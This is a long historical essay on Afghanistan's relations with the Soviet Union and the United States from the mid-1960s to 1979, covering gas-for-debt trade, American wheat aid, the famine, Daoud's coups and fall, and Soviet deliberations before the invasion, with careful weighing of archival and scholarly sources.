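These figures leave out Soviet grants and the work of Soviet engineers, so they do not match the aid drawn each year, but the trend is clear. In 1966 Afghanistan received almost four times as much in Soviet goods as it sent back, and by 1970 it was sending back nearly as much as it received. In 1972 the government paid more in total on its arms debt and for Soviet civilian technicians than the $11 million it drew in new aid, although the credits may have covered part of the technicians' bill.

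### Gas for debt

The extra exports were mostly natural gas. In the early 1960s Soviet technicians found deposits in northern Afghanistan that they estimated at more than 250 billion cubic metres. Soviet aid helped build one pipeline to the Soviet border and another to a power station and a fertiliser plant inside Afghanistan. By 1970 the export pipeline carried 2.4 billion cubic metres a year, worth $14 million, or about 40 per cent of Afghan exports to the Soviet Union. The Afghan government could not spend this money freely, because the gas went towards repaying Soviet aid.

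The Soviet Union paid $5.70 per thousand cubic metres for Afghan gas, while buyers in Western Europe had agreed to pay about $12 for Soviet gas. At the European price, Afghanistan's exports would have been worth about $29 million a year. The difference of $15 million was larger than the Soviet aid Afghanistan drew in either 1971 or 1972.

The comparison makes the Soviet price look worse than it was. Afghanistan delivered its gas at the Soviet border, while the European price was for future deliveries and had to cover pipelines across much of the continent. Afghanistan had no pipeline to any other foreign customer, and Soviet credits had paid for much of its gas industry. The price of the gas that Iran piped to the same southern Soviet republics would be a closer comparison.

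On the other hand, Afghan gas saved the Soviet Union the cost of bringing supplies from more distant fields in Central Asia and freed Soviet gas for sale in Europe. A fair price was probably between $5.70 and $12, but the Afghan government had only one buyer and owed that buyer money. By Pekáček's figures, gas revenue grew from $8 million in 1969 to $35 million in 1975.

### A low priority in Washington

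American aid also peaked in 1964, at $42 million by Pekáček's count. That presumably includes food, since USAID's *Administrative History* (2025) lists only $20 million in the agency's own commitments to Afghanistan that year. Those commitments fell to $8 million in 1965, then rose to $10 million in 1966 and $24 million in 1967. In March 1967 Rostow expected American aid to fall from $34 million in that financial year to $18 million in the next. He told Johnson that the tighter American approach worried Afghan ministers, who mainly wanted to hear that the United States was not backing away.

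The Vietnam War was taking up American money and attention, and Johnson was cutting foreign aid generally. Robert Komer, on the National Security Council staff, called Afghanistan a "far lower priority than many other foreign policy matters", according to McMahon and colleagues' roundtable on Rakove's book. Under Eisenhower and Kennedy, the fear of losing the country to the Soviet bloc had led to new projects. By the mid-1960s the border with Pakistan was open and the Soviet Union was applying no obvious pressure, so American diplomats in Kabul had fewer dangers to cite when making their case to Washington.

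Afghan officials kept appealing to American prestige, but for smaller gains. When American contractors were building the road from Herat to the Iranian border, the Afghans argued that a narrow road would reflect badly on American generosity, and they got another 0.7 metres of width.

Richard Nixon, who had argued for more aid to Afghanistan as vice president in 1954, became president in 1969. That August his administration adopted a policy statement, quoted by Pekáček, which called for a nonaligned Afghanistan able to limit Soviet influence. The statement accepted that the United States could not exclude that influence and should not compete to be the leading power there. It recommended modest aid, some military training and visits by senior officials, which it described as relatively inexpensive. Vice President Spiro Agnew visited early in 1970. Young protesters threw things at his motorcade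 and demanded that the United States leave Vietnam.

### Wheat on conditions

As American development aid declined, food made up a larger share of the total. The CIA found that almost two-thirds of all American aid up to mid-1971 dated from before 1965, and that food had accounted for nearly 45 per cent of the aid since then.

The United States had first sent grain in late 1946, despite British objections. Under Eisenhower, Public Law 480 set up a permanent programme for disposing of surplus American crops abroad. Title II allowed gifts of food in emergencies. Rakove writes in his reply to the roundtable that Afghanistan was the only country to receive Title II wheat consistently, and that it did so for almost a decade. American officials privately doubted that the country qualified, but chose to be generous because they were competing with the Soviet Union. In November 1960, the United States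 gave 50,000 tons, according to The Press's *U.S. Wheat For Afghanistan* (1960).

This arrangement ended in 1966. From then on Afghanistan generally had to buy its American wheat on credit, and the United States required farming reforms in return, especially greater use of fertiliser. The demand was sensible, since the new dwarf wheat needed fertiliser to produce its high yields. But the United States did not reliably pay for the fertiliser. Papers of the World Bank (1968) record no American loan funds for it in the 1969 financial year. Without another lender, Afghan officials expected to halve either the fertiliser used per acre or the area they treated.

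Prime Minister Mohammad Hashim Maiwandwal, a former ambassador to Washington, visited Johnson in March 1967. Johnson took "particular pleasure" in welcoming him back, according to the American Presidency Project's *Joint Statement Following Discussions With the Prime Minister of Afghanistan* (1967). The Americans were preparing a $4.6 million loan for equipment in the Helmand Valley and expected to decide within a month on $13 million for a power station at the Kajakai dam. On 31 March, after reporters pressed him, Maiwandwal suggested that the United States stop bombing North Vietnam. In response, Johnson insisted on approving every Afghan aid request himself.

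Maiwandwal soon needed American help. Hotaki, an Afghan living in the United States, had publicly accused the CIA of operating in Afghanistan, causing an uproar in Kabul. Under the constitution of 1964, the prime minister had to answer to an elected parliament. On 28 April the American ambassador, Robert Neumann, urged Washington to announce the next wheat sale and the Kajakai project before Maiwandwal appeared before it. In his telegram, which the State Department later published, Neumann warned that Maiwandwal "may already be past saving". But the uproar began to subside after Maiwandwal told parliament that the accusations were unsubstantiated rumours. He resigned later that year.

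Rakove argues that Johnson's slowness in approving one wheat sale helped to destabilise an Afghan government, evidently Maiwandwal's. Neumann's telegram partly supports him, because the ambassador thought an announcement would help. But Neumann blamed most of the damage on the accusations against the CIA. Terry Anderson objects in the roundtable that Johnson, with a war abroad and riots at home, could hardly have been expected to focus on Afghanistan. Rakove answers that he is criticising needless punishment. Johnson found time to review and reject small Afghan requests in 1968, during the Tet Offensive, a major communist attack across South Vietnam.

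One of those rejections, of a food package for Afghanistan in the spring of 1968, failed by accident. Johnson's office telephoned his decision to a member of Rostow's staff, who heard "approved" instead of "disapproved". Before anyone noticed, Neumann had told the Afghans that the sale would go ahead. Rostow explained the mistake in *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson* and offered Johnson two options, to let the sale proceed or to withdraw it on the ground that Afghanistan was spending too much on its army. Johnson wrote "No choice" beside his selection and let the sale proceed.

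The second option rested on a new law, the Symington amendment of 1967, which required the president to withhold economic aid from a country that spent excessively on its armed forces. A State Department note described another measure, the Conte-Long amendment, which required him to deduct from a poor country's aid whatever it spent on sophisticated weapons. The Conte-Long amendment exempted Iran and Turkey, among others, but not Afghanistan. The Afghan government could therefore now lose economic aid from one superpower if it took arms from the other. Rostow warned that using the Symington amendment against the wheat sale would also endanger the rest of the American aid programme, then worth $8.2 million.

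### Drought and famine

The rains failed in 1970 and again in 1971. In 1970 the planning minister, Sarabi, expected the cereal harvest to be about 16 per cent smaller than the year before, a loss of 600,000 to 700,000 tonnes. He asked the United States for 100,000 tonnes of wheat (Sarabi, 1970, *Letter From the Afghan Minister of Planning (Sarabi) to the Ambassador*).

As the shortage worsened, the United States provided most of the relief. The State Department's *Airgram Toaid A-71 From the Embassy in Afghanistan*, which Washington received in March 1972, lists 100,000 tons of wheat as a gift and another 100,000 tons sold on long-term credit. Together they made up two-thirds of the wheat from foreign donors. The World Food Programme sent 30,000 tons and China about 15,000. The Soviet Union sent 2,000 tons of wheat seed and 10,000 tons of animal feed, which the embassy said arrived too late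 to do much good.

The Afghan government sold wheat in provincial centres at a controlled price. In Kabul the market price fell by 12 per cent between September 1971 and February 1972. For people who could not afford even the controlled price, the government set up a "Food for Work" programme that paid labourers in wheat. It employed more than 89,000 people in its first months. The embassy concluded that the country had come through the drought with minimal hardship.

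In September 1972 the State Department was discussing famine in the western mountains and how to prevent the "same type of suffering that occurred last year" (*Telegram 169365 From the Department of State to the Embassy in Afghanistan*, 1972). Officials considered dropping wheat from military transport aircraft over Chakhcharan, Qala-i-Naw and Bamiyan. A photograph from that year, published by Religion News Service, shows schoolchildren in the mountain province of Ghor, where UNICEF was using them to get food to starving families.

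The embassy had judged the situation too much by conditions in the capital and the amount of wheat delivered. American wheat moved by rail from Karachi and by lorry to Kabul, but the highways the superpowers had built ran around the central mountains. Slow payments to lorry drivers and poor coordination between ministries caused further delays.

Rakove also blames the Food for Work programme, which the embassy had praised. American officials and consultants had encouraged the Afghan government to tie relief to rural construction, which fitted Washington's preference for "self-help". But the hungriest places were often not those with the most available workers, and Rakove calls the results disastrous. Historians regularly list the famine among the causes of Daoud's coup in July 1973.

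### An army and schools without taxes

The famine showed how little the government could do outside the main towns, even after more than fifteen years of large-scale aid. In *The Fragmentation of Afghanistan*, the political scientist Barnett Rubin attributes this weakness to a rentier state, in which foreign money let rulers build an army and a school system without developing a tax system or winning public consent.

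According to this argument, a government that taxes people has to send officials to them, find out what they own and usually give them something in return, such as services or a say in how it spends the money. A government that lives on aid can avoid this bargain. It negotiates with foreign ambassadors instead, and it can use a foreign-equipped army against subjects who resist. Its schools also produce young people who expect government jobs and have political opinions. If the aid falls, the government lacks the revenue to employ them and has little support in the countryside.

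Much of this fits Afghanistan. The Soviet Union equipped the army, and Rostow told Johnson in 1967 that the United States had a "near-monopoly" of aid to education. Rakove pointed out in his interview with CISAC that the government never developed an efficient tax system. When aid declined in the late 1960s, the government cut development spending because it had no other revenue to replace the aid.

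Some of the figures supporting the argument are less convincing. Pekáček cites an estimate that from the early 1970s more than two-thirds of government revenue came from foreign aid, most of it Soviet. That is hard to reconcile with the mere $11 million or $12 million a year in Soviet aid that Afghanistan drew at the start of the decade. Even over the whole third plan, Soviet aid paid for 36 per cent of development spending, which was only part of the budget.

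Aid also cannot have caused the original weakness. Amanullah lost his throne after raising taxes, decades before the superpowers arrived, and Rakove notes that later attempts to raise revenue did not make the government popular. Heavier taxes in the 1950s might have produced another revolt rather than a bargain with taxpayers. The argument explains more persuasively why the weakness lasted, since foreign money removed much of the pressure to try raising taxes again.

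The king made one serious attempt to win consent by creating an elected parliament under the 1964 constitution, but it had no legal parties to organise its members. Flaten (1972), in *Afghan Politics*, told his superiors at the State Department that parliament was due to meet on 13 March 1972, but that its lower house had reached a quorum only twice by mid-May. That October the foreign minister, Musa Shafiq, told the American secretary of state that Afghanistan's "experiment in democracy" had delayed its development. Rogers (1972), in *Telegram From Secretary of State Rogers to the Department of State*, reported that the government had now decided to concentrate more on development.

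### How independent was Afghanistan?

The CIA's memorandum of January 1973 described Afghanistan as "essentially independent of Soviet control", despite its reliance on Soviet arms and money. The analysts pointed out that the Afghan government had joined no alliance, followed neither superpower's economic model and stayed on good terms with the United States and China.

The evidence largely supports them, though their claim that the government had never altered its basic policies is too strong. The government had given way over French oil drilling in 1952 and kept most American projects out of the north. These concessions were limited, and it still chose its own ministers and settled with Pakistan in 1963 without asking the Soviet Union. But the Soviet leaders were content with a neutral neighbour and had asked for little, so the Afghan government's record did not show whether it could resist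 a serious demand.

The memorandum also judged Afghanistan's independence by what the government did, and paid little attention to who might replace it. It gave the number of men trained in the Soviet Union but discussed only whether they could use their weapons. Six months later, Afghan officers overthrew the king. The coup did not put Afghanistan under Soviet control, so it did not disprove the memorandum's verdict, but it showed how weak the government had been at home.

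Rakove argues that these quiet years also reduced Afghanistan's diplomatic leverage, because détente, the easing of tension between the superpowers, came early there. An Afghan minister could no longer expect to get a better American offer by hinting that he would otherwise turn to the Soviet Union. Johnson's treatment of Maiwandwal is good evidence for this. American officials had worried about losing the country in 1956, but in 1967 Johnson was willing to hold up its wheat over a remark to reporters.

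Détente was only one reason Afghanistan lost leverage. The Vietnam War and cuts in the American aid budget would have hurt it anyway. The United States still sent 200,000 tons of wheat during the drought, and the Soviet Union promised another $121 million in 1972. Both governments accepted a neutral Afghanistan, but they never formalized this in an agreement like the one Britain and Russia signed in 1907. Rakove considers this a serious failure because it left nothing to restrain them when relations worsened in the late 1970s.

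## Daoud's turn from Moscow and the coup of April 1978

### The coup of July 1973

Zahir Shah was in Italy for medical treatment when his cousin Daoud overthrew him on 17 July 1973. Daoud had been out of office for ten years, and he could not return by appointment because the 1964 constitution barred the royal family from serving as ministers. Officers trained in the Soviet Union backed him, according to the CIA's *Predicting the Soviet Invasion of Afghanistan*. The coup met little resistance. Daoud abolished the monarchy and made himself president and defence minister. The Soviet Union and India recognised his government two days later, and the king abdicated in August.

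In 1963 the king had removed Daoud without a fight because the army obeyed the king. By 1973 a small group of officers in Kabul could change the government on their own, and Daoud took power with their help. He was now vulnerable to the same kind of coup.

Mitrokhin writes that Taraki warned the KGB of the plot on 17 October 1972 and that a second informant supplied specific plans in May 1973. The Soviet government did nothing effective to stop the coup, and it soon had reason to be satisfied with the result. Daoud made his first foreign visit as head of state to Moscow, in June 1974. Later that month, according to the Wilson Center's *Decree of the CC CPSU Secretariat* (1974), Soviet party officials approved a message for the KGB to pass to Karmal and Taraki. The text, published as the Wilson Center's *Top Secret Attachment, by KGB cipher Kabul* (1974), praised the visit and told the two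 men to stop fighting each other and unite their factions "based on cooperation with the republican regime", meaning Daoud's government.

### Looking for other patrons

Daoud owed his office partly to Parcham's allies and had given several of them ministries. Over the next two years he removed most of them, including the interior minister, Faiz Mohammad. *Telegram 1418 From the Embassy in Afghanistan to the Department of State* (1976) called the cabinet changes of September 1975 the "most graphic demonstration" of a steady move away from reliance on the Soviet Union. Daoud also founded his own party, and a new constitution in February 1977 made Afghanistan a one-party state. Mitrokhin writes that the KGB saw Daoud's party as a threat to the communists and told PDPA leaders to infiltrate and undermine it.

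Daoud first sought money from Iran, which had grown rich when oil prices rose in 1973 and 1974. The Shah promised about $2 billion over ten years, nearly three times what the Soviet Union had committed to Afghanistan by the end of 1971. Much of it was for a railway from Kabul to Iran, which would have given Afghan merchants a route to the sea that neither Pakistan nor the Soviet Union could close, though it would have given Iran the same kind of leverage. According to Mitrokhin, the KGB worked against both the railway and American plans for a metal works and a network of hospitals.

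Very little of the Iranian money arrived, and nobody laid any railway track. Iran had overspent its oil income by 1976, and the Shah cut back his promises. Daoud also sought loans from Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Iraq, and China offered a credit of $60 million. The Chinese credit paid for irrigation in Parwan province, textile production and a hospital in Kandahar, but Afghanistan had not committed all of it by July 1978.

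Alexander Puzanov, the Soviet ambassador, gave that figure to the new American ambassador, Adolph Dubs, who reported their conversation to the State Department. Puzanov also told Dubs that most of the about forty Soviet aid agreements signed since the April coup rested on a 1975 commitment to Daoud. Talks on these projects had stalled under Daoud for "a number of reasons", which Puzanov did not name. Puzanov had a motive to present the new agreements as the result of earlier commitments. But if he was right, Daoud had left a good deal of Soviet aid unused while he waited for Iranian money.

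Daoud also tried to loosen the Soviet hold on the officer corps. He sent officers to India and Egypt, whose armies also used Soviet weapons, so that they could train on familiar equipment without going to the Soviet Union. In March 1977 he confided to the American ambassador, Theodore Eliot, that the Soviets had once tried to dissuade him from using India for training. According to Eliot's report to the State Department, Daoud said he had told the Soviets it was none of their business.

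These courses supplemented the Soviet ones. Under Daoud, Afghanistan sent more men to the Soviet Union each year than before and kept ordering Soviet arms, so his army became more dependent on Moscow even as his foreign policy moved away from it.

### Pakistan again

Daoud had returned to office as committed to Pashtunistan as ever. In response, Pakistan sheltered and armed Afghan Islamists who opposed him. In July 1975 some of them started an uprising in the Panjshir valley, north of Kabul, which government forces soon put down. Shattering Afghanistan's *The April Revolution* describes this as a Pakistani attempt to overthrow Daoud. The American embassy thought that both governments had been stirring up trouble across the border, that the uprising had given Daoud "a good scare", and that he had also learned from the crisis that forced him from office in 1963.

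Daoud and Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, by then Pakistan's prime minister, exchanged visits in the summer of 1976. The catalogue entry for *Bhutto visits Daoud* (1977), an Afghan Films newsreel of one meeting, describes the meeting as a historic rapprochement. General Zia ul-Haq overthrew Bhutto in July 1977, but Daoud continued the talks with Zia and visited Pakistan in March 1978. The two governments seem to have come closer to a settlement than at any time since 1947, though they signed no agreement.

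A settlement would have made Afghanistan less dependent on Soviet trade routes and diplomatic support. It would also have taken away a useful excuse for Daoud to stay out of the Asian collective security agreement that the Soviet Union wanted Afghanistan to join. The American embassy reported that the Afghans had refused mainly because the agreement would freeze existing borders, including the Durand Line. They also did not want to offend China.

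### The meeting with Brezhnev

Daoud went back to Moscow in April 1977, and the best-known story about his presidency comes from this visit. In the version in Lumen Learning's textbook *Rise of Anti-Soviet Sentiment*, he asked to see Brezhnev privately about Soviet efforts to unite Khalq and Parcham. Brezhnev said Afghan nonalignment was important to the Soviet Union but warned him about experts from NATO countries working in northern Afghanistan. Daoud answered that the Soviet Union would never dictate how Afghans governed their country.

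The story rests on a memoir that Abdul Samad Ghaus, a senior Afghan foreign ministry official who travelled with Daoud, published in exile in 1988. Ghaus writes that the quarrel broke out at a formal session of both delegations, and that Daoud then told Brezhnev he no longer needed the private meeting. If so, Daoud may never have made his complaint about the communist factions.

Ghaus admired Daoud and was writing after the Soviet invasion, when defiance of Brezhnev looked brave and far-sighted, so he may have sharpened the words. But the substance is believable, because the Soviet Union had objected to Western experts in the north since 1952, and five weeks before the Moscow visit, with Ghaus in the room, Daoud had told Eliot that Afghanistan would fight for its independence if necessary and "would never accept dictation from anyone".

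Daoud was quarrelling with his main supplier but had not broken with it, and the rest of the visit went ahead as usual. Net-Film's listing for a Soviet newsreel describes the two governments signing a treaty on economic cooperation and Soviet leaders raising their glasses at a Kremlin reception. Daoud also toured the Moscow factory that had built the limousine Khrushchev gave him in 1955.

### What Washington offered and what it missed

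Henry Kissinger visited Kabul in November 1974 and again in August 1976. On the first visit he watched *buzkashi*, a game in which horsemen fight over an animal carcass. According to McMahon and colleagues, that trip is one of the few episodes he left out of his very long memoirs. The Americans resumed work in the Helmand Valley after that visit but did not try to compete with Soviet or Iranian money.

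The Carter administration, which took office in January 1977, was friendly too. In March, Eliot told Daoud that if Congress agreed, the United States could double its military training programme for Afghans the next year. The offer was small. If the programme was still about the size it had been up to 1972, doubling it would have brought it to some forty men a year, roughly a ninth of the number going to the Soviet Union. That October the secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, passed on an invitation for Daoud to visit Carter, but Daoud died before he could make the trip.

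The introduction to the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1977–1980, Volume XII* describes American interest in Afghanistan before the spring of 1978 as minor and mostly concerned with narcotics. In February 1977 the American embassy had called the opium trade the only significant problem between the two countries.

Daoud did tell the Americans that he was anxious about communism. In August 1977 he complained to Eliot about how much communist literature was entering Afghanistan by post and smuggling. He said he still believed in the domino theory, the idea that one country's fall to communism would bring down its neighbours. Eliot replied, according to his report to the State Department, that the Soviet Union was having setbacks elsewhere. They agreed that most of the literature was too boring to have much effect, though Daoud said people read it anyway. In Eliot's report, neither man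 mentioned communists in the army.

In February 1976 the embassy had reported that Daoud was "in full control of his military" and that the new chief of staff, Haider, was "totally his man". In April 1977 Eliot predicted that Daoud would stay safely in power for another two to five years. Carter Malkasian, in the roundtable by McMahon and colleagues, argues that American diplomats got most of their information from the ruler and his circle, and had few sources among religious leaders, tribal leaders or the poor. He faults them for not considering that something like the coup might happen, but not for failing to predict it.

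His criticism seems fair. The American agencies had warned in 1962 that Soviet training of officers would eventually affect Afghan politics, and officers had overthrown a government in 1973. The embassy was probably right that the generals were loyal to Daoud, but majors and colonels led the tanks against him.

### A murder and the arrests

Khalq and Parcham reunited in mid-1977. On 17 April 1978 someone shot and killed Mir Akbar Khyber, a leading Parcham thinker, outside his home in Kabul. The PDPA blamed the government. Mitrokhin's editors note that several sources suspect Khyber's rivals in Khalq, and nobody has established who killed him. Thousands joined his funeral procession and turned it into a demonstration against Daoud's government.

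Daoud responded by ordering the arrest of the PDPA's leaders. Mitrokhin dates the arrests of Taraki, Karmal and others to 25 April, but his editors' chronology gives 26 April. *Trying to Seize Power in Afghanistan* (1978), a press report in the CIA's files, says that government radio announced the arrest of seven communist politicians on Wednesday (26 April). The police probably began the arrests late on the 25th and continued after midnight.

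They arrested the politicians but not the party's military officers. They were also slow to deal with Hafizullah Amin, who ran the party's secret organisation in the armed forces. According to the party's official history, published after the coup, police guarded Amin at home for several hours before taking him to prison, and he used the time to write orders for a coup and send them to the officers through a colleague named Faqir.

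In Mitrokhin's account, by contrast, members of the Central Committee who were still free met secretly, set the coup for the morning of 27 April and put Amin's deputy, "Figir" (almost certainly the same man), in charge of it. The official history appeared when Amin was one of the most powerful men in the country, and it flatters him. But Shahnawaz Tanai, a Soviet-trained special forces officer who took part in the coup, also believes that Amin gave the order. Tanai told RFE/RL more than four decades later that "the conditions were not ready for a coup", but that the aftermath of Khyber's murder had forced Amin to act.

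The party could still act because it had prepared for arrests. Soviet officials had intended the Central Committee's secret substitutes to help the party survive repression, but the arrangement also left people free to organise a revolt.

### The fighting of 27 April

The main rebel forces were the 4th and 15th tank brigades and some commandos, with support from the air force and air defence. Major Aslam Watanjar commanded the first battalion of the 4th brigade. Colonel Abdul Qadir, the senior air force officer in the plot, directed the military operation. Both men had also helped Daoud seize power in 1973.

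Watanjar's tanks drove into Kabul from their base on the city's eastern edge and reached the presidential palace around midday. Daoud was inside with his ministers, discussing what to do with the prisoners. The palace guard fought back, and other units stayed loyal or waited to see who would win. During the afternoon Qadir's aircraft began to attack the palace. The rebels freed the party leaders from prison and took the radio station.

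That evening Radio Afghanistan announced the overthrow of the government. According to ADST, an association that records the memories of American diplomats, Americans in Kabul recognised who was behind the coup because the announcement used the word *khalq*. The air attacks grew heavier around midnight. By morning Daoud, his brother Naim and most of his family were dead. The rebels also killed his vice-president and the ministers of defence and the interior.

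Accounts of Daoud's death differ. Murphy's Reuters report, *Moderate, two radicals share top Afghan jobs*, says the rebels executed him. In a version repeated by Wikipedia's *Saur Revolution*, soldiers shot him and Naim after they came out of the palace holding pistols. Few people on Daoud's side survived to say which was true. Murphy also quotes sources in Kabul who thought thousands might have died in the two days of fighting, but they were guessing within days of the event, and the true number may be much lower.

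Afghans call the coup the Saur Revolution, after the Afghan month in which it took place. On the afternoon of 28 April, an envoy from Taraki went to the Soviet embassy and reported that the rebels had crushed the last resistance.

### What Moscow knew

Several of the plotters had links with the KGB. Mitrokhin writes that a KGB officer had long maintained "an agent relationship" with Qadir, who led the military side of the coup. He also identifies Gulabzoi and Rafi, the two men who warned the KGB of the plot, as agents. The rebels drove Soviet tanks and flew Soviet aircraft, and *The Take-Down of Kabul* describes them as officers who had trained in the Soviet Union. Many people at the time therefore assumed that the Soviet government had organised the coup.

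Some scholars still see a Soviet plan behind the coup. Gibbs (2000), in *Afghanistan: The Soviet Invasion in Retrospect*, contrasts two books on the subject. Ralph Magnus and Eden Naby argue that the Soviet Union "certainly" supported the coup, if it did not direct it, as part of a long effort to gain control of Afghanistan. Diego Cordovez and Selig Harrison think that the superpowers' clients more often manipulated their patrons. Gibbs prefers the second view because Magnus and Naby rely largely on conjecture and ignore the Soviet documents.

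Those documents suggest that the Soviet government learned of the coup about a day in advance and did not want it. The KGB station reported the warning by express telegram on 26 April. Puzanov told the Politburo that Daoud's security service might be provoking the party's remaining leaders into "extreme measures" that would destroy it, and KGB headquarters had similar fears. These were secret messages between Soviet officials, who had no obvious reason to deceive one another. For the first three days the Soviet news agency, TASS, called the event a military coup, not a revolution.

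Taraki's behaviour supports the same conclusion. On 29 April he met Puzanov and the KGB's station chief at the house of the TASS correspondent. He complained that the party could have taken power three years earlier if the Soviets had not wrongly advised it to support Daoud. The Soviet officials rejected this and said Daoud had needed time to discredit himself. Taraki had nothing to gain from inventing such a grievance, since his envoy had asked for quick Soviet recognition the day before.

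American intelligence reached much the same conclusion without seeing these messages. In July 1978 the CIA's *Interagency Intelligence Memorandum Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency* reported no evidence that the Soviet Union had been directly involved in the coup. Eliot had told the State Department in May that Afghanistan had "fallen into the Soviet orbit", citing Soviet actions since the coup and the new leaders' past ties to the Soviet Union, but he did not claim that the Soviets had planned it.

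Other evidence is weaker than it first appears. A paper of April 1979 by four senior Soviet leaders, printed in the Cold War International History Project's *Documents on the Soviet Invasion of Afghanistan* (2001), calls the party's victory "rapid and rather unexpected". The sentence describes the confusion of the party's enemies, so it may mean that the coup surprised those enemies, not Moscow. An account published by the National Security Archive says the Kremlin had been "quite pleased" with Daoud. That fits Soviet policy in 1974 better than Soviet policy in 1977, after his cabinet changes and his quarrel with Brezhnev.

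Soviet military intelligence might still have known more than the KGB. Hundreds of Soviet advisers worked with the Afghan forces, and some of them may have noticed tank crews loading ammunition. No document shows that they took part in the planning. But the Soviet government had at least several hours to warn Daoud, and there is no sign that it tried. Soviet officials feared that the coup would fail and destroy the party, and they do not seem to have been concerned with saving Daoud.

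### Why Daoud's attempt failed

Daoud may have turned from Moscow too late. Iran had no large sums to offer before 1973, and by then the Soviet Union had been training and equipping the Afghan army for seventeen years. Officers sent to India or Egypt in 1975 would have needed many years to reach senior posts, and Daoud was in his late sixties. He could have done more in his first period in office, but American officials had refused him arms and few other countries could have supplied them.

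Daoud may also have moved too fast, provoking the Soviet Union before he had anyone to replace it. But the messages of April 1978 suggest that Soviet leaders had not decided to remove him. Their pressure on Khalq and Parcham to unite was not necessarily a response to his change of course, because they had already asked for unity in 1974, when they were praising him. At most, his turn away from Moscow gave Soviet officials less reason to restrain the Afghan communists. It also gave the communists more reason to fear him, since he had driven their allies from office and made their party illegal.

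The army was the more immediate cause. Daoud had removed leftists from the cabinet but left many in command of troops. Iranian loans and better relations with Pakistan could have reduced his dependence on Soviet aid and trade over several years, but neither could protect him from a tank battalion in Kabul. In *Political Letter from USSR Ambassador to Afghanistan A. Puzanov*, a May 1978 report to his ministry mostly about class conflict and economic decline, Puzanov (1978) noted that Daoud's order to arrest the party's leaders had helped to bring him down. The arrests showed the communist officers that they might be next, but left them in command of their tanks and aircraft for another day.

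## From coup to invasion, April 1978-December 1979

The officers who won the fighting in Kabul handed power to the party's civilian leaders within days. Taraki became head of state and prime minister, with Karmal and Amin among his deputies. The new government repeatedly asked the Soviet Union for soldiers in 1979, and Soviet leaders refused until December. The soldiers they sent that month killed Amin, who was by then the country's leader and had been asking for Soviet troops.

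### Decrees and killings

Taraki's government ruled by decree. It cancelled many peasants' debts to their landlords and abolished the bride price, which a bridegroom paid to his wife's family. It sent students and party workers into the countryside to teach people, especially girls, to read. According to *Reassessing Soviet Motives for Invading Afghanistan* (Gibbs, 2006), it also announced that it would seize land above a fixed limit of at most sixty hectares per holding and give it to poor peasants. But nobody had surveyed who owned what, and the party members who arrived in the villages with soldiers often just gave orders. By the summer of 1978 villagers were rebelling, as they had against the reforms that led to Amanullah's overthrow in 1929.

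Taraki and Amin also acted against rivals within the party. They sent Karmal to Czechoslovakia as ambassador, then expelled him from the party and accused him of treason. Khalq imprisoned, tortured and shot members of Parcham, along with many people who belonged to neither faction. In October 1978 the Soviet Communist Party sent a representative to Kabul to stop the repression, but it continued.

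Nobody knows how many people the regime killed. Lyakhovskiy (2007), in *Inside the Soviet Invasion of Afghanistan and the Seizure of Kabul*, writes that in September 1979 Amin published a partial list of 12,000 people the state had executed, and that some estimates reach 50,000. The American embassy estimated that the regime had murdered about 6,000 political prisoners. The list is the best evidence for a minimum, since the government issued it, but Amin had just overthrown Taraki and probably wanted to blame the deaths on him.

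### A treaty with one patron, a break with the other

On 5 December 1978 Taraki and Brezhnev signed a Treaty of Friendship, Good-Neighbourliness and Cooperation in Moscow. The Soviet Union promised to respect Afghan nonalignment, but the two governments also agreed to consult each other and take suitable joint measures to protect their security. The new treaty gave the Soviet Union a legal argument for sending help, whereas the 1931 treaty had barred it from interfering. Taraki told Soviet leaders in March 1979 that after the treaty the Americans had understood that the West had "finally lost" Afghanistan, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Meeting of Kosygin, Gromyko, Ustinov, and Ponomarev with Taraki in Moscow*.

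American aid had continued for a few months after the coup. Then, on 14 February 1979, armed men stopped Ambassador Dubs's car in Kabul and took him to a hotel room. American diplomats urged the Afghan authorities to negotiate, but Afghan police stormed the room while Soviet advisers were at the scene, and Dubs died of gunshot wounds. Nobody has established who the kidnappers were or who shot him. The Carter administration did not send another ambassador, leaving a chargé d'affaires in charge of the embassy. It also cut its aid sharply, which left the Soviet Union as the only superpower Taraki's government could ask for help.

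### The rising in Herat

The government needed help a month later, in mid-March, when the people of Herat, the main city of western Afghanistan, rose against it and much of the army's 17th division joined them. Soviet leaders heard that more than a thousand people had died. Later estimates run as high as 25,000.

Taraki blamed 4,000 soldiers from Iran and Pakistan who, he claimed, had crossed the border in Afghan clothes. Some fighters probably came from abroad, and Iran had expelled many Afghan workers, who had their own reasons for anger. But Andropov, the head of the KGB, believed that about 20,000 local civilians had taken part.

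### The Politburo changes its mind

The Politburo met on Saturday 17 March, without Brezhnev. That morning Amin had told Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, that the army had everything under control. Two or three hours later, Gromyko learned that an artillery regiment in Herat had fired on its own side. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Transcript of CPSU CC Politburo Discussions on Afghanistan* shows that most members leaned towards intervention that day.

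Gromyko said that "under no circumstances may we lose Afghanistan". Andropov agreed, and accepted that the world would call the Soviet Union an aggressor. Dmitry Ustinov, the defence minister, had plans ready either to fly an airborne division into Afghanistan in a single day while other divisions waited at the border, or to send in two divisions. Andrei Kirilenko, who chaired the meeting, wondered whether Soviet troops would end up fighting ordinary Afghans, but still supported Ustinov's proposal to help the Afghan army with Soviet units.

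The prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, was the most cautious. He did not want to press the Afghans to request troops and wanted to use force only as a last resort. He proposed more material aid, and suggested waiving even the discounted price that Afghanistan paid for Soviet arms. The Soviet Union was the only buyer of Afghan gas, and in one evening Kosygin persuaded his colleagues to raise the price it paid by two-thirds, from 15 to 25 roubles per thousand cubic metres, as emergency aid.

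Kosygin then telephoned Taraki. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Telephone Conversation between Soviet Premier Alexei N. Kosygin and Afghan Premier* records that Taraki expected Herat to fall within a day and admitted that his government had no active support among its people. He asked for Soviet tanks and aircraft with Afghan markings, and for Tajik, Uzbek and Turkmen soldiers from Soviet Central Asia dressed as Afghans. Kosygin replied that the whole world would know within two hours.

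Kosygin also asked what had happened to the hundreds of Afghan officers who had trained in the Soviet Union. Taraki answered that most were "Moslem reactionaries" whom he could not trust. He was making excuses, and his own government had imprisoned or shot many commanders, but his answer is further evidence that Soviet training did not reliably produce communists.

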